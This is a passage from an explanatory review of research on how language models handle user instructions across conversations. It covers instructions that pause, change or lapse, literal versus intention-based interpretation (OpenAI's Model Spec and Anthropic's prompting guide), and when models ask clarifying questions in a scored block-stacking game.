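Cahyono tried two remedies for omissions in replies to users who seemed anxious, preferred brevity and had asked the assistant to keep it simple. The first was an instruction never to leave out information that could change the user's decision, and to mention any omissions. Models then disclosed nearly all their omissions but restored little of the missing content. Gemini still left out something critical in 58% of answers, down from 68%. The second remedy had the model list the essential points without seeing the user's profile, then write the reply with the profile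 in view. This restored more of the content in four of the five models. Because the model chooses the essential points before it sees the profile, the user's preference can affect only how it words them.

### Instructions that pause, change or end

A user may cancel an instruction, replace it, make it conditional or suspend it for a single reply. Suppose the user in the meeting example writes on Friday, "Give me a full page this time." The three-sentence rule should pause for that reply and apply again on Monday. A system that replaces the earlier instruction with the latest one would keep writing full pages.

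Yang's method handles this by giving every instruction a scope and a status. The scope may be the whole conversation, the current turn, the next few turns or any turn that meets a condition. The status changes as the conversation goes on, so that "just this once" suspends an instruction without deleting it. Yang distinguishes between breaking an instruction that is in force and still following one that has lapsed, and uses both to score a reply:

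Score = average compliance with instructions in force − 0.2 × share of lapsed instructions still followed

A reply that fully follows four current instructions but also follows one of two lapsed ones scores 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Yang accepts only replies that score above 0.95.

It is hard to tell whether a model is still following a lapsed instruction. Suppose a user raises a length limit from 500 words to 800. A reply of 400 words obeys both limits, so it doesn't show that the model is still following the old one. Likewise, after a ban on the first person ends, a reply may omit "I" because its content didn't require it. Instructions that only ban something made up 38% of the lapsed instructions in Yang's data, and Yang excluded them from this part of the score. Any test of "keep it short" has the same problem, because a later reply may be short for other reasons.

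Yang trained three Qwen3 models on simulated 30-turn conversations, teaching them to begin their reasoning by writing down the current state of the instructions. Average scores on five public benchmarks rose by 6.4 points for the model with 4 billion parameters, 10.3 for the one with 8 billion and 12.7 for the one with 32 billion. The largest model gained 14.7 points on conversations with several turns and 8.6 on single requests, so learning to track changes probably helped in addition to general practice in following instructions. The smallest model gained nearly the same amount on both. Yang points out that most existing tests of long conversations only add instructions, so the gains are better evidence that the models keep instructions than that they drop them at the right time.

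Such a record also can't settle whether an ambiguous instruction like "keep it short" applies to the current turn or to the whole conversation. In Yang's simulations, another language model made that decision.

### Literal wording or likely intention

A developer could train a model to follow the wording of an instruction or to infer what the user wants. In the meeting example, a model that follows the wording would write Tuesday's summary in English and explain the lease at full length, because the user asked for French only on Monday and for three sentences only in summaries. But it would also squeeze the 11 tasks into three sentences. A model that infers intentions could make an exception for Thursday, but it could also shorten the lease explanation because the user likes short summaries. The results on tool settings and brevity suggest that models make this kind of mistake fairly easily.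 Following the wording also doesn't help with a bare "keep it short", which sets no limits.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the version of October 29, 2026, argues that models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values. A new subsection explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Loupia's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants. The model should not mention the pregnancy that the user had confided in another conversation.

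The pregnancy example is of limited use because nearly everyone would agree on the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticizes many of the new examples for this reason, arguing that their answers are overdetermined and give no guidance on difficult cases. A harder example would be a user who asked for brevity last week and now has a question about a medicine. The Model Spec also describes a goal, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect it, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes.

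Anthropic's advice to developers emphasizes wording more. In 2025, Anthropic said it had trained its Claude 4 models to follow instructions more precisely than earlier ones, and warned customers that they might have to ask for extra effort that earlier models had made unprompted. Its current guide, *Prompting best practices*, lists "literal instruction following" among the points to know about Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. The guide also warns that a Claude model asked to "suggest some changes" will sometimes only suggest them, even if the user wanted it to make them. A strictly literal model would not extend an instruction about one item to the others. If a developer asked for a source under the first paragraph of a report, the model would add one only there. This behavior is predictable, but it requires the developer to state the scope every time.

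One company's text describes the judgment it wants models to have, and the other's advises people on how to write requests, so the two are less opposed than they sound here. A developer can want a model to understand intentions and still tell customers not to rely on it to do so.

When neither the wording nor the context settles the scope, a model can ask. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask when the answer is worth the points they lose by asking. In its game, a speaker tells the model to stack blocks but sometimes leaves out the colour or the number. The natural guess is that these match the previous stack. This guess is always right for a speaker called Pia, but for another, Lisa, it is right for only four of 12 incomplete instructions. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 5.

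If p is the chance that the guess is right, guessing earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points on average. Asking earns 10 − 5 = 5, provided the model then builds correctly, so a model should ask whenever p is below 0.75. It should guess with Pia, for 10 points, and ask Lisa, because guessing with her loses 3.3 points on average. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all reported less confidence after Lisa's incomplete instructions than after Pia's. But they didn't use this to decide when to ask, and either asked both speakers too often or guessed too readily. As in PairPref, the models made a distinction when asked about it but didn't act on it.

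Outside a game, the right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does. If an assistant drops "keep it short", the user sees a long reply and can easily repeat the instruction. If it applies the instruction too widely, it may leave out a warning without the user ever finding out. That favours reading a bare "keep it short" narrowly, at least where health, money or safety is at stake. The balance is different for a rule such as "never accept invitations to crowded events", because an assistant that drops it may accept an invitation while the user is offline. Repeated questions also burden users, and Li and colleagues gave avoiding them as one reason for studying memory.

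If users give a reason for an instruction, the model often doesn't need to ask when it applies. Anthropic's guide recommends replacing "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech program will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce them. The reason limits the rule to replies that will be read aloud, whereas "never" suggests that it covers every reply. A model that applies the reason can leave ellipses out of those replies and still use them when the same user wants a printed letter.
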